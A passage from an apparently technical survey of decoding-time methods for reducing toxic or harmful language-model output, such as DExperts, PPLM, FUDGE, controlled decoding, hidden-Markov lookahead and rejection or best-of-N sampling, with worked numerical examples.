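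The ratio between the expert's and the anti-expert's probabilities can give a rare token far too much weight. If the example also included a stray word fragment with a probability of 0.001 under the base model and the expert but 0.00001 under the anti-expert, the ratio would be 100, its square 10,000, and the fragment's weight 10. The fragment would take about 81% of the total, even though its probability is at most 0.001 under any of the models. Liu and colleagues prevent this by removing the base model's unlikely tokens before adding the other logits. They keep the smallest set of tokens that together hold 90% of the base model's probability and set the remaining logits to minus infinity. The expert and the anti-expert can then only reorder tokens that were already likely under the base model.

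DExperts and GeDi are closely related, although their formulas look different. If the expert and the anti-expert were a single class-conditional model given the labels "good" and "bad", Bayes' rule would make P⁺(v | x)/P⁻(v | x) proportional to P(good | x, v)/P(bad | x, v). Ignoring length correction, GeDi multiplies each token's probability by a power of the probability of "good", while DExperts uses a power of the odds. The difference matters when a text looks harmless. If one token leaves the probability of "good" at 0.999 and another lowers it to 0.99, GeDi with ω = 30 favours the first by a factor of only 1.3, while DExperts with α = 2 favours it by about 100. This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues found that combining the models' predictions directly steered better than estimating class probabilities from them.

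#### Smaller models, less data and no expert

To reduce toxicity, Liu and colleagues trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million that no annotator had. The expert is there mainly for contrast, because both models learn the style of internet comments and subtracting one from the other removes most of it. Steering a 774-million-parameter model with 124-million-parameter models reduced toxicity as much as steering it with larger ones, but made the text somewhat less fluent.

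Finetuning on far less data, about 650 toxic comments and an equally small set of clean ones, still reduced toxicity to about the level of GeDi. It took roughly three minutes on one graphics processor. More data improved the result further. Building an anti-expert for one community's idea of harmful language therefore takes little data and computation.

A version with only an anti-expert uses the base model as its own expert. Setting z⁺ = z gives

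softmax( (1 + α)z − αz⁻ )

In the three-token example, the weights are now the cube of the base probability divided by the square of the anti-expert's, and "idiot" falls only from 50% to 28%. In the experiments, this version still reduced toxicity more than GeDi did, but its text was less fluent and less varied than the full method's. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a weaker contrast between the two models. Cubing the base probabilities probably contributes too, since it has the same effect as lowering the temperature to one third.

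Subtraction alone also gives little guidance about what to write instead. In a sentiment experiment, Liu and colleagues used prompts for which all 25 of GPT-2's continuations were negative. The full method made 36% of continuations positive. The version with only a negative anti-expert made 4% positive, but it used a lower α. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes contrastive decoding, which uses the same formula with a weak "amateur" model in place of the anti-expert. Contrastive decoding also excludes tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's.

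#### Steering a model through its outputs

DExperts needs the base model's predictions but not its weights. Liu and colleagues showed this with Ada, a version of GPT-3 for which OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 highest log-probabilities at each step. Log-probabilities work as well as logits because they differ only by a constant that softmax cancels. Liu and colleagues reweighted those 100 tokens and sampled among them, and toxicity fell to about the same level as with GPT-2. Other researchers have used the difference z⁺ − z⁻ to transfer the effects of finetuning from a small model to a large one ("What separates finetuning from control during generation").

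In Liu and colleagues' tests, DExperts took between two and about three and a half times as long as the base model. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) repeated the toxicity experiment with three copies of the smallest GPT-2 and measured a tenfold slowdown. Three models of equal size should take roughly three times as long as one, so much of the slowdown is probably due to the implementation.

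They also tried prompts designed to elicit prejudice without slurs, and 1.5% of the outputs still counted as toxic, compared with none on ordinary prompts. They think the anti-expert, which was trained on openly toxic comments, had seen too little harm expressed in neutral words. That is plausible, but they give no figure for plain GPT-2 on the same prompts, so the difference may partly reflect harder prompts. The toxicity classifier can also miss such prejudice, in which case the true rate is higher.

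### Changing the state behind the logits

A language model's layers turn the text so far into lists of numbers called hidden states. A fixed matrix W, with one row per token, then turns the last hidden state h into logits z = Wh, apart from a constant for each token. Changing a hidden state therefore changes the logits, even though the weights stay the same.

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early method of this kind, PPLM. A small classifier reads the model's hidden states and estimates whether the text has a wanted property, such as a positive tone. Before drawing each new token, PPLM computes the gradient, the direction of change that would raise this estimate fastest, and shifts the network's stored record of the earlier tokens a little in that direction, typically 3 to 10 times. To detoxify text, it shifts the record against the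 gradient of a toxicity classifier.

Dathathri and colleagues found that unchecked changes soon led to unnatural text that satisfied the classifier. They added a KL penalty to keep the new predictions near the old ones, and also mixed the two. PPLM is slow because it computes gradients repeatedly. Liu and colleagues found that it took about 25 seconds to generate 20 tokens, about 270 times as long as the base model took.

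Later work avoids much of this cost by changing only the last hidden state. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, add a vector u_t to h at each position t in the answer:

softmax( W(h + u_t) )

The logit of token v changes by the dot product of u_t and the token's row in W. The program fits these vectors to one prompt at a time, starting from zero. For the smaller models, it draws 16 answers, scores them with a reward model, and adjusts the vectors to make the tokens in the better answers more likely. It does this 16 times and returns the best of the 256 answers. This requires no backpropagation through the network's layers.

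This kind of change cannot produce every distribution. In Llama-3-8B, one of the models tested, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the possible changes to the logits span at most 4,096 of about 128,000 dimensions. If two tokens have nearly identical rows in W, their logits change by almost the same amount, so a vector of modest size cannot suppress one and spare the other. The method also cannot reduce a token's probability to exactly zero, and neither can finetuning.

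The vectors also depend only on the position, not on the words already written. Suppose "idiot" is unacceptable after "You are an" but acceptable after "She wrote an", in a sentence about the title of Dostoevsky's novel. If both openings have the same length, u_t lowers the logit of "idiot" equally after both, whereas the exact rule would lower it only after the first. For these reasons the target σ generally lies outside the reachable set, as Entesari and colleagues acknowledge. They aim for the reachable distribution q with the smallest KL divergence D(q‖σ), as penalized reinforcement learning does.

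To limit the distance, Entesari and colleagues penalize half the variance of the logit changes in u_t, weighting each token by its original probability. The length of u_t is a poor guide to its effect, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. When u_t is small, the variance penalty is close to the KL divergence at that step. For example, if the original probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first logit falls by 1, the penalty is 0.125 and the exact divergence is 0.111. The approximation is poor for large changes. If the first logit falls by 5, the penalty is 3.1 and the exact divergence is 0.65.

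In a test with 100 prompts and a model of 1.2 billion parameters, the penalty cut the measured divergence, summed over an answer, from 162 to 47.5, which is still large. The average best reward was slightly higher. A plain penalty on the vectors' length kept the divergence below 1, but the reward was lower than from choosing the best of 256 unsteered answers. The experiments covered general helpfulness and programming, so they do not show how well the method suppresses harmful text.

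### Using the model's own layers

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) separates methods that need auxiliary models or classifiers, such as GeDi, DExperts and PPLM, from methods that use only the model itself for guidance. An example of the second kind is self-constrained decoding, which Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *DSCD*. It applies the final step that produces logits to earlier layers too, so each layer yields its own prediction of the next token.

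The program picks three layers to stand in for an anti-expert. The "toxic" layer is the one where the hidden states for a safe and an unsafe answer lie furthest apart. The "safety" layer is the one whose prediction differs most from the toxic layer's, and the "hallucination" layer is the one whose prediction differs most from the final layer's. With q_T, q_S, q_H and q_E for the predictions of the toxic, safety, hallucination and final layers, the method computes

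q_B(v) = q_H(v) − q_S(v) + q_T(v)

and samples in proportion to q_E(v)/q_B(v). Only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability in the final layer are eligible. As printed, the formula can make q_B negative, which leaves its logarithm undefined. Elsewhere Dong and colleagues speak of subtracting logits, which would avoid the problem.

Finding the toxic layer for each prompt requires a safe and an unsafe answer, so a faster version uses a layer chosen in advance, such as layer 28 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat. The layer with the largest gap is not necessarily where toxicity arises, because distances between hidden states tend to grow with depth anyway. In an ablation on that model, using only the toxic layer helped less than using all three.

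The measured benefit depends heavily on which model judges the answers. The full method raised the average share of safe answers from 57.5% to 65.9% according to one classifier, but only from 42.9% to 45.7% according to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Dong and colleagues say that the first classifier reacts to particular tokens, not to the meaning of the text. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from avoiding certain words.

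### No estimate of how the text will end

GeDi and PPLM classify the text written so far, DExperts compares two predictions of the next token, and self-constrained decoding compares next-token predictions from different layers. None of these methods estimates ψ(x, v), the expected potential of the finished text.

A model trained on whole toxic comments also learns how they begin, so it can partly anticipate toxic text. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", after which an anti-expert may prefer "her" to "his" because toxic text often follows "her", though the word itself is harmless. With perfect class-conditional models and no length correction, GeDi's P(good | x) would be the share of good texts among all the labelled texts that begin with x. That share depends on how the people who wrote those texts finished them, so it is a poor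 guide to how a base model's text will turn out if the model tends to finish the same opening differently.

In the earlier two-token example, the base model usually produces a bad second token after A. But if toxic and clean comments begin with A equally often, the expert and the anti-expert cancel out at the first step, and A keeps its probability of 0.5. DExperts then does no better than penalizing only the bad second token. Raising α strengthens the correction only at the second step.

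Minimally invasive steering is a partial exception because its reward applies to finished answers, so it could learn to avoid A in the same example. But it learns by trial and error for each prompt, and its vectors cannot depend on the text the model has written so far. Liu and colleagues mention another approach, FUDGE, which trains a classifier on partial texts to predict whether the finished text will have the desired property.

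## Predicting how a partial text will end

The exact next-token rule needs ψ(x, v), the expected potential of the finished text once token v follows the partial text x. The most direct way to estimate it is to sample, which means appending v, letting the base model finish the text many times, and averaging the potentials of the results. The estimate is right on average but takes a lot of computation. With 10 candidate tokens at each of 20 steps and 100 continuations per candidate, one short answer takes 20,000 continuations. Sampling also tends to miss rare outcomes. If one ending in 10,000 is bad, 100 continuations will contain no bad ending 99% of the time, so the estimate will usually fail to distinguish a risky token from a safe one. Most methods therefore train a model in advance to predict ψ from the partial text.

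### Learning from finished texts

In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a classifier on the openings of texts, labelling each opening by whether the whole text was acceptable. A 20-token text yields 20 training examples, all with the same label. The opening "You are such a" is labelled bad when the text continues with an insult and acceptable when it continues with "help". If 70% of the texts with that opening end acceptably, the classifier minimizes its error by outputting 0.7, which is the value of ψ for a hard ban. During generation, the classifier's output replaces ψ in the next-token rule.

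This makes the program plan ahead. Asked to write about space, FUDGE produced the phrase "mysterious ship", although "ship" was not on its list of space words, because the phrase led easily to one that was. In a harder test, GPT-2 had to complete rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets in the right metre and end the sentence there. Yang and Klein trained on 10 million texts by GPT-2, which contained practically no correct couplets, so they trained separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence ending and added their log-probabilities. FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, against 21% for a finetuned model and never for plain GPT-2. (Shakespeare himself scored 45%, which says more about the automatic checker than about Shakespeare.)

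The 0.7 in the example has to be a share of the base model's texts. If people wrote the training texts, the classifier, like GeDi, learns how people finish an opening. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, proved that FUDGE's labelling method leads to the right function, under some regularity conditions, if the base model generates the training texts. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on fixed texts scores a partial text by how those texts continue, but the right score changes when the model being steered changes.

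Predicting a graded reward requires regression instead of classification. In *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023), Deng and Raffel trained a small GPT-2 to predict a comment's final rating, between 0 and 1, from each opening portion of the comment. They weighted the squared error by the length of the portion, so the full text of a 20-token comment has 20 times the weight of its first token alone. During generation, the program adds β times the predicted rating to the logit of each of the most likely next tokens. They trained the predictor on two million human-written comments, so it has the mismatch just described.

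Mudgal and colleagues also used squared error, but on texts from the base model. The average is the prediction that minimizes squared error, so their network learns V(x), the average reward of the texts that the base model would write from x onward. The sampling rule multiplies the probability of each token v by exp(βV(x, v)). The exact rule for the potential exp(βr) uses the average of exp(βr) instead. In the earlier two-token example with β = log 9, the average rewards after A and B are −0.9 and −0.1. The factors are then 0.138 and 0.803, compared with exact values of 0.2 and 0.911, so A starts 15% of texts instead of 18%.

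The gap grows with β. If the weight of bad texts is divided by 1,000 and an opening turns bad half the time, the exact rule halves that opening's weight, because the acceptable half of its continuations keeps its weight. The average-reward rule divides the opening's weight by about 32. The larger reduction may suit a cautious developer, but it removes many harmless texts along with the bad ones. Mudgal and colleagues show that their rule is optimal for a different objective, which trades average reward against KL divergence separately at each token. Regressing on exp(βr) itself would recover ψ, though with a large β a few extreme texts would dominate the training.

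### Learning from the next step, or from the target

The reward for a single finished text is a noisy estimate of the average reward over possible endings. Mudgal and colleagues' second method, CD-Q, replaces that observed reward with the network's own predictions one token later. It moves V(x) toward the average of V(x, v) over the next tokens v, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and uses the real reward only at the end of the text. The training texts can then come from any source, as long as the base model is available to supply those probabilities.

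Soft Q-learning applies the same idea to ψ. It penalizes violations of the backward recursion, measured on a logarithmic scale, and so aims at the correct function for exp(βr). The weakness of both methods is that a function that gives every partial text the same value satisfies the condition everywhere except at the end. Information about bad endings therefore has to pass backward one token at a time, along with any errors.

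Zhao and colleagues (2024) start from the target distribution σ instead. Multiplying p0(x) by the current estimate of ψ(x) and rescaling gives a distribution π over partial texts of a given length. If ψ is right, π matches the distribution of partial texts in samples from σ. Their method, contrastive twist learning, therefore minimizes D(σ‖π) at every length. Each training step raises log ψ on partial texts from σ and lowers it on partial texts from π, and the two changes cancel once the distributions match. They chose this direction of the divergence because it penalizes π for missing partial texts that occur under σ, which makes an early mistake less likely to rule out a partial text that would have ended well.

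Samples from σ are hard to get. If the potential is a hard ban that most texts pass, a program can generate texts from the base model and keep the acceptable ones. For other potentials, Zhao and colleagues generate whole texts and weight them by their true potential. An older method, SIXO, also needs samples from σ, but it trains a classifier to distinguish the openings of those samples from openings written by the base model. The ideal classifier's odds that an opening x came from σ are σ(x)/p0(x), which equals ψ(x) up to a constant factor.

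In this table, r is the reward or rating of the finished text, a is 1 if that text is acceptable and 0 otherwise, and t is the length of the partial text x. The sums run over next tokens v, and p0(v) is the base model's probability of v after x.

| Method | Loss at each partial text x | What it learns | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | −a log ψ(x) − (1 − a) log(1 − ψ(x)) | Chance of an acceptable ending | Labelled texts, ideally from the base model |
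| Reward-augmented decoding | t × (V(x) − r)² | Average rating | Rated texts, in practice by people |
| Controlled decoding, FUDGE version | ½(V(x) − r)² | Average reward | Scored texts from the base model |
| Controlled decoding, CD-Q | ½(V(x) − Σ p0(v)V(x, v))² | Average reward | Any scored texts, plus the base model's probabilities |
| Soft Q-learning | (log ψ(x) − log Σ p0(v)ψ(x, v))² | ψ | Any scored texts, plus the base model's probabilities |
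| SIXO | Classification error, σ against p0 | ψ, up to a constant | Samples from σ and from the base model |
| Contrastive twist learning | D(σ‖π), once per length | ψ, up to a constant per length | Samples from σ and from π, exact or weighted |

### The price of each token

A network that reads one candidate text at a time has to run once per candidate. Yang and Klein therefore considered only the base model's 200 likeliest tokens, which is one reason they cannot guarantee the wanted property. Deng and Raffel reduced the computation in each run by using a network that reads strictly from left to right. Its calculations for earlier tokens stay valid when a new token arrives, so the program can store and reuse them. For a 100-token text with 20 candidates at each step, the network processes 2,000 tokens instead of about 100,000. With GPT-2 Small as the scorer, generation took 3.4 times as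 much computation as normal for GPT-2 Large, but only 1.03 times as much for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA.

Zhao and colleagues designed the ψ network to score the whole vocabulary in one pass. Mudgal and colleagues also tried scoring blocks of several tokens. The base model writes a few alternative blocks, and the program keeps the one with the highest predicted reward and continues from it. This method reached the same reward as choosing among complete answers, but needed up to ten times fewer alternatives.

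### Why ordinary reward models misjudge fragments

A method called ARGS skips this training and applies an existing reward model to the unfinished text, adding β times the model's score for the fragment to each candidate's logit. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains that these scores can be arbitrary. A reward model usually learns from pairs of finished answers, and its loss depends only on the difference between their two scores. Because the loss doesn't include scores for fragments, two reward models can agree on every finished answer, fit the data equally well, and still give any fragment entirely different scores.

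In the extreme case, the reward model gives every fragment a score of zero and evaluates only the finished text. Steering then has no effect until the last token, so in the two-token example it penalizes only the bad second token. A reward model that gives incomplete sentences low scores could make steering worse than no steering, since it would favour whichever token makes the fragment look finished, such as an early full stop.

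*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) compared fragment scores with final scores on 50 prompts and found that the correlation rose steadily as the text grew, so real networks do not score fragments at random. This is limited support for steering, which depends on ranking different next tokens after the *same* opening, because some prompts may lead to better answers than others, and that alone would produce a correlation. The correlation is also lowest early in the text, where the choice of token can affect the most.

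Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, compared ARGS with a value model trained on partial texts with the usual squared error. On the small model Qwen3-1.7B, ARGS raised a reward model's average score for harmlessness from −6.47 to −3.51, but lowered the score for helpfulness from 1.81 to −9.57. The value model raised harmlessness to 12.99 and helpfulness to 3.13. Part of its advantage may come from a better reward model, since it was trained with one of 8 billion parameters and ARGS used one of 1.7 billion.

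Rashid and colleagues' remedy, PARGS, trains the reward model on fragments as well. If people preferred answer 1 to answer 2, PARGS treats, for example, the first ten tokens of answer 1 as better than the first ten of answer 2. With enough data, the difference between two fragments' scores reflects the chance that the first leads to an answer people prefer to the second's. The scores then do depend on how the fragments end, but in the preference data rather than in the base model's output.

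PARGS does not sample from σ either. Its scores don't satisfy the backward recursion, so they don't cancel from one step to the next as ψ does, and the probability of the finished text depends on the scores of all its fragments. Rashid and colleagues consider this tradeoff necessary for fast generation.

The evidence for PARGS is mixed. When summarizing Reddit posts, its average reward was 2.36, against 1.57 for ARGS and 0.32 for the FUDGE version of controlled decoding. On dialogues the three scored −0.88, −0.97 and −1.08, with standard errors of about 0.2, so the differences could be due to chance. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, found that CD-Q did better than both ARGS and PARGS. They attribute this to CD-Q's prediction of future reward, and object that the opening of a losing answer isn't necessarily bad. The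 two studies used different versions of controlled decoding, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they don't establish a stable ranking of the methods.

### A future that can be summed exactly

Each of these networks learns ψ for one potential, so a new definition of unwanted text requires new training. In *TRACE Back from the Future*, Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) instead approximate the base model once, with a much simpler model whose possible continuations a program can sum exactly. They then compute ψ for the simpler model.

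The simpler model is a hidden Markov model. At each step it is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. It draws a token from that state's own list of probabilities, then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the present one. Once the state is known, the earlier words have no further influence on what comes next. Take a toy version with two states, "calm" and "hostile", and a vocabulary of three words:

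| | From calm | From hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Next state is calm | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Next state is hostile | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Writes "thanks" | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Writes "listen" | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Writes "idiot" | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Texts have three tokens, and any text containing "idiot" is bad. The program first works backward from the end. Let b₂ be the chance, given the state at the second token, that the third token is acceptable. A calm state writes an acceptable token with probability 0.95 and a hostile one with probability 0.6, so

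b₂(calm) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.915

b₂(hostile) = 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.67

One step earlier, both remaining tokens have to be acceptable. The program reuses the values it has just computed:

b₁(calm) = 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.915 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.823

b₁(hostile) = 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.915 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.495

These numbers cover all nine ways of finishing the text, but the program never has to list those endings. With a real vocabulary and 20 tokens, there would be far too many endings to list. The backward pass doesn't depend on the words written, so the program runs it once and stores the results.

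The forward pass runs during generation and estimates the present state from the words so far. Suppose the first state is calm or hostile with equal probability. If the first word is "thanks", the joint probabilities are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for calm and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for hostile, so the state is calm with probability 0.857. After "listen" they are 0.175 and 0.25, and calm has only 0.412. Combining these with the backward values gives the lookahead:

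ψ(thanks) = 0.857 × 0.823 + 0.143 × 0.495 = 0.776

ψ(listen) = 0.412 × 0.823 + 0.588 × 0.495 = 0.630

For "idiot", ψ is zero. If the language model gives the three words probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, multiplying by ψ and rescaling makes them 0.496, 0.504 and 0. A plain ban on "idiot" would have left "listen" at 0.556 rather than 0.504. The further reduction comes from what tends to follow "listen", although the word itself is harmless.

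If the program draws "listen", it uses its estimate to calculate the probability that the next state is calm, which is 0.412 × 0.9 + 0.588 × 0.2 = 0.488. It then updates this probability for each candidate second word, as before, and combines the results with b₂.

TRACE also works with softer potentials, as long as they are products of one weight per token. "Idiot" might have a weight of 0.1 instead of 0, and the backward pass then averages products of weights. Weng and colleagues fit the weights to an existing classifier's ratings by minimizing the squared error of the logarithm, which penalizes scoring toxic text too high more than scoring harmless text too low. The penalty for predicting 0.5 is about 7.5 times as large for a text rated 0.1 as for one rated 0.9.

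Fitting weights for a new property took at most ten seconds, and generation took about 1.1 times as long as with the base model alone. To enforce two properties at once, a program multiplies their weights. But like a fixed logit bias, token weights don't depend on context, and Weng and colleagues confirm that neural classifiers match the ratings more closely. They argue that summing exactly over possible continuations makes up for this lower accuracy.

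The other approximation is the hidden Markov model itself. Weng and colleagues trained two for Google's Gemma-2B, one on a million samples and one on ten million, and the second steered better. However much data is used, though, the model's predictions depend on the text so far only through its hidden state, and 1,024 states can carry at most 10 bits of information.

#### Letting the language model read the past

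*Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the weakness with the words "they fired the coach after just one". Replacing "coach" with "employee" barely changes a standard hidden Markov model's prediction, although "season" and "game" should become much less likely. The paper's method, LTLA (Learning to Look Ahead), uses the summary of the text already present in the language model's last hidden layer. A small added layer turns that summary into probabilities for the hidden Markov model's states, which the hidden Markov model then uses to predict the rest of the text.

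In the toy example, suppose the prompt shows a kind teacher talking to her class, and the added layer makes the first state calm with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. Then ψ is 0.817 for "thanks" and 0.778 for "listen". Steering now reduces the probability of "listen" relative to "thanks" by 5%, instead of 19%.

Two design choices keep computation low. LTLA runs the language model only once per step, on the text so far, and uses the ordinary forward update for the candidates. It also uses one fixed set of transition and token probabilities for all texts, so the stored backward values remain valid. On GPT-2 Large, generation took 14% longer with LTLA than with the base model alone.

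LTLA reduced next-token perplexity by 60% compared with a standard hidden Markov model, but reduced perplexity on whole continuations by only 10–15%. The added layer influences where the hidden Markov model starts, and its effect fades as the text goes on. LTLA should therefore be best at predicting unwanted outputs within the next few words. The 10-bit limit for 1,024 states still applies, because the improved summary has to pass through the same hidden states.

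For rules that a program can check exactly, steering with either kind of hidden Markov model works better than steering with a learned classifier. When a sentence had to contain given words, both kinds succeeded every time, while FUDGE succeeded 47% of the time. No program can check toxicity exactly, so neither kind is guaranteed to prevent it.

### Steering only where the model hesitates

Any errors in the estimate of ψ add up when it is applied at every token. Hu and colleagues steer only when the base model is uncertain about the next token. They measure this uncertainty by entropy, the probability-weighted average of −log p over the possible next tokens. With natural logarithms, a choice between two tokens at 95% and 5% has an entropy of 0.20, and an even choice among three has 1.10. A threshold of about 1 worked best across their models. When the entropy is below the threshold, they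 sample from the base model as usual and don't run the value model.

Steering between 20% and 80% of tokens generally gave the best results, and steering a larger share lowered the scores in some cases. Steering the same number of randomly chosen tokens worked less well. Steering only the first few tokens was competitive for safety but not for helpfulness. Harmful prompts made the models less certain, so the same threshold led to more steering on them. With about 20% of tokens steered, the method matched choosing the best of eight complete answers while using roughly a quarter of the computation.

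Entropy measures uncertainty, though, and a model can give a bad token high probability. In the two-token example, the base model produces a bad output 90% of the time after A. The entropy there is only 0.33, so the program would not intervene where the model is most likely to fail. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens have large effects later on. Their tests measure average scores, which would hardly reveal an occasional failure of this kind.

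They also trained the value model to fit only the average of its values over the whole text to the final reward, instead of fitting each partial text's value to that reward. They argue that the usual loss wrongly treats all openings of a text as equally responsible for its reward. With enough data this objection fails, because a squared error averages over the different endings of each opening. The new loss has the defect that Rashid and colleagues found in ordinary reward models. For a 20-token text with a reward of 1, values of 0 for the first 19 openings and 20 for the full text fit perfectly but give no guidance until the end.

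Even so, the new loss raised the harmlessness score on Qwen3-1.7B from 12.99 to 16.25 and the helpfulness score from 3.13 to 5.53. Hu and colleagues report that the usual loss produced nearly identical values for all tokens, while the new one gave lower values to passages they had deliberately spoiled. Training evidently doesn't reach the useless solution, although the loss doesn't rule it out.

### Putting a price on harm

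Even with a perfect ψ, the developer must decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety. In Chittepu and colleagues' method, LARA, the developer makes this trade-off by setting a limit on average harm. LARA steers by the combined score r − λc, where r is a reward model for helpfulness, c is a cost model for harm, and λ is a Lagrange multiplier that sets how much each unit of harm lowers the score. It looks for the λ at which the average of c just meets the limit.

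Suppose half of the base model's answers are harmful. Harmful answers have a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of 0, but harmful answers also get one more point of reward because they comply with the request. With β = 1, the target multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by exp(1 − λ). Steering for helpfulness alone (λ = 0) raises the share of harmful answers from 50% to 73%. Lowering the share to 10%, or odds of 1/9, requires λ = 1 + log 9, which is about 3.2.

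Real cases have no such formula, but the average cost under the target never rises as λ increases, so a binary search finds the right value. The program generates several answers to each of a small set of prompts, scores them once, and reweights the same answers for every λ it tries, without any retraining. For Llama-3.2-3B, the search gave λ = 0.6. When Chittepu and colleagues used the combined score to choose among complete answers, smaller values of λ put the cost over budget and larger ones reduced helpfulness more than necessary.

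The same λ is only a heuristic for methods that steer token by token, because they don't sample from the target for which LARA computed it. In the tests, a separate reward model rated answers from ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q as less helpful than the unsteered model's, though they were also less harmful. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers instead, changing λ barely affected the ratings of those chosen from complete samples. Chittepu and colleagues think GPT-4o-mini merges helpfulness and harmlessness into a single measure of quality, because its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models.

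A limit on average harm also does little to rule out rare disasters. A model can stay within it while occasionally giving an extremely harmful answer. If such answers occur once in a million, the small set of samples used to find λ will almost certainly contain none, and the search will choose λ as if they did not exist.

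## Reweighting and selecting whole texts

Judging a finished text is easier than predicting how a partial one will end. Several methods therefore generate complete texts with the base model and apply the potential φ afterwards, by discarding some texts, choosing among them or weighting them. Sequential Monte Carlo also applies φ at intervals during generation.

### Rejection sampling

A program draws a text from the base model, accepts it with probability φ(s), and otherwise discards it and tries again. The accepted texts follow σ exactly, like the texts the judge approves in the Bayesian reading of σ. The overall chance of acceptance is Z, so the program needs 1/Z draws on average.

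With a hard ban and a share ε of bad texts, Z is 1 − ε, and the program needs 1/(1 − ε) draws on average to get an acceptable text. That is about 1.01 draws for ε = 0.01, and if one text in 100,000 is bad, the number of extra draws is negligible. If the program instead keeps only bad texts, it needs 1/ε draws on average to find one, which is 100 in the first case and 100,000 in the second.

Some prompts can be difficult even when the average ε is low. If the base model answers one prompt badly 99.9% of the time, rejection takes 1,000 draws on average, so a real system has to stop at some point and return a refusal. The user also can't read the answer as the model writes it, because the test runs on the finished text.

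Soft potentials can make rejection sampling slow even when bad texts are rare. An acceptance probability can't exceed 1, so the program has to divide φ by its largest possible value. Suppose φ = exp(r), the score r can reach 7, and nearly all texts score about 0. The program then accepts a typical text with probability e⁻⁷, so it needs about 1,100 draws on average to accept one.

Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, measured acceptance rates when the aim was to find toxic text. They used TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes simple stories, and set the potential φ to a classifier's probability of toxicity. Rejection sampling accepted 0.99% of stories, or about one in 100. The accepted stories had an average toxicity of only 0.38, because stories with low toxicity scores are much more common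 than those with high scores. Raising the potential to the tenth power lifted the average to 0.91 but cut the acceptance rate to 0.06%, or about one in 1,700.

#### What an imperfect test lets through

Rejection sampling removes only the bad texts that the test catches. Suppose the test misses a share f of them and never flags a harmless text. Of all draws, a share 1 − ε is harmless and a share εf is bad but undetected, so the share of bad texts among those accepted is

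εf / (1 − ε(1 − f))

With ε = 0.01 and f = 0.1, this rate is 0.001/0.991, or about 0.001. The test makes bad texts about ten times rarer, and running it again on the same text changes nothing. A soft penalty that multiplies the weight of bad texts by f has the same effect. A second test that also misses 10% would bring the rate down to about 0.0001, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's. Two classifiers trained on similar data will probably miss many of the same texts, such as insults in polite language.

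False alarms slow the process and make the result slightly worse, because rejecting harmless texts raises the share of bad texts among those accepted. If the test also rejected half of all harmless texts, that share would be 0.002 instead of 0.001.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling draws N texts, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. If every acceptable text outscored every bad one, the result would be bad only when all N texts were bad. This has probability ε^N, where ε is the probability that a single text is bad. With ε = 0.01, three draws would reduce the failure rate to one in a million.

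Unlike rejection sampling, best-of-N also changes the balance among acceptable texts. Let u be the share of the base model's texts that score lower than a given text. The winner ranks below u only if all N texts do, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives the factor by which best-of-N multiplies the probability of a text at rank u:

N × u^(N−1)

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use this formula to show that with N = 64, about half of all winners come from the top 1% of the base model's texts. The factor never exceeds N, so the KL divergence from the base model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.2 for N = 64.

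The factor depends only on rank. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the winner unchanged but would greatly alter the exp(βr) target. A developer using best-of-N therefore controls the strength of selection through N, with no β to choose.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling keeps every text and records how much each one should count. The texts can come from any proposal q that is able to produce all the texts in the target. Each gets the importance weight

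w(s) = p0(s) × φ(s) / q(s)

The average weight estimates Z. Picking one of the texts at random, with probability proportional to its weight, gives an approximate sample from σ.

If the base model is the proposal, the weight is φ(s). With φ = exp(βr), this procedure is soft best-of-N, which picks text i with probability exp(βr_i) / Σ exp(βr_j). It approaches the target as N grows, and Wang and colleagues cite a proof that the remaining KL divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In the earlier case, half of all texts are bad and the target divides their weight by 9, leaving 10%. Soft best-of-N returns a bad text 30% of the time with two draws, mostly when both draws are bad, and about 11% of the time with 16 draws.

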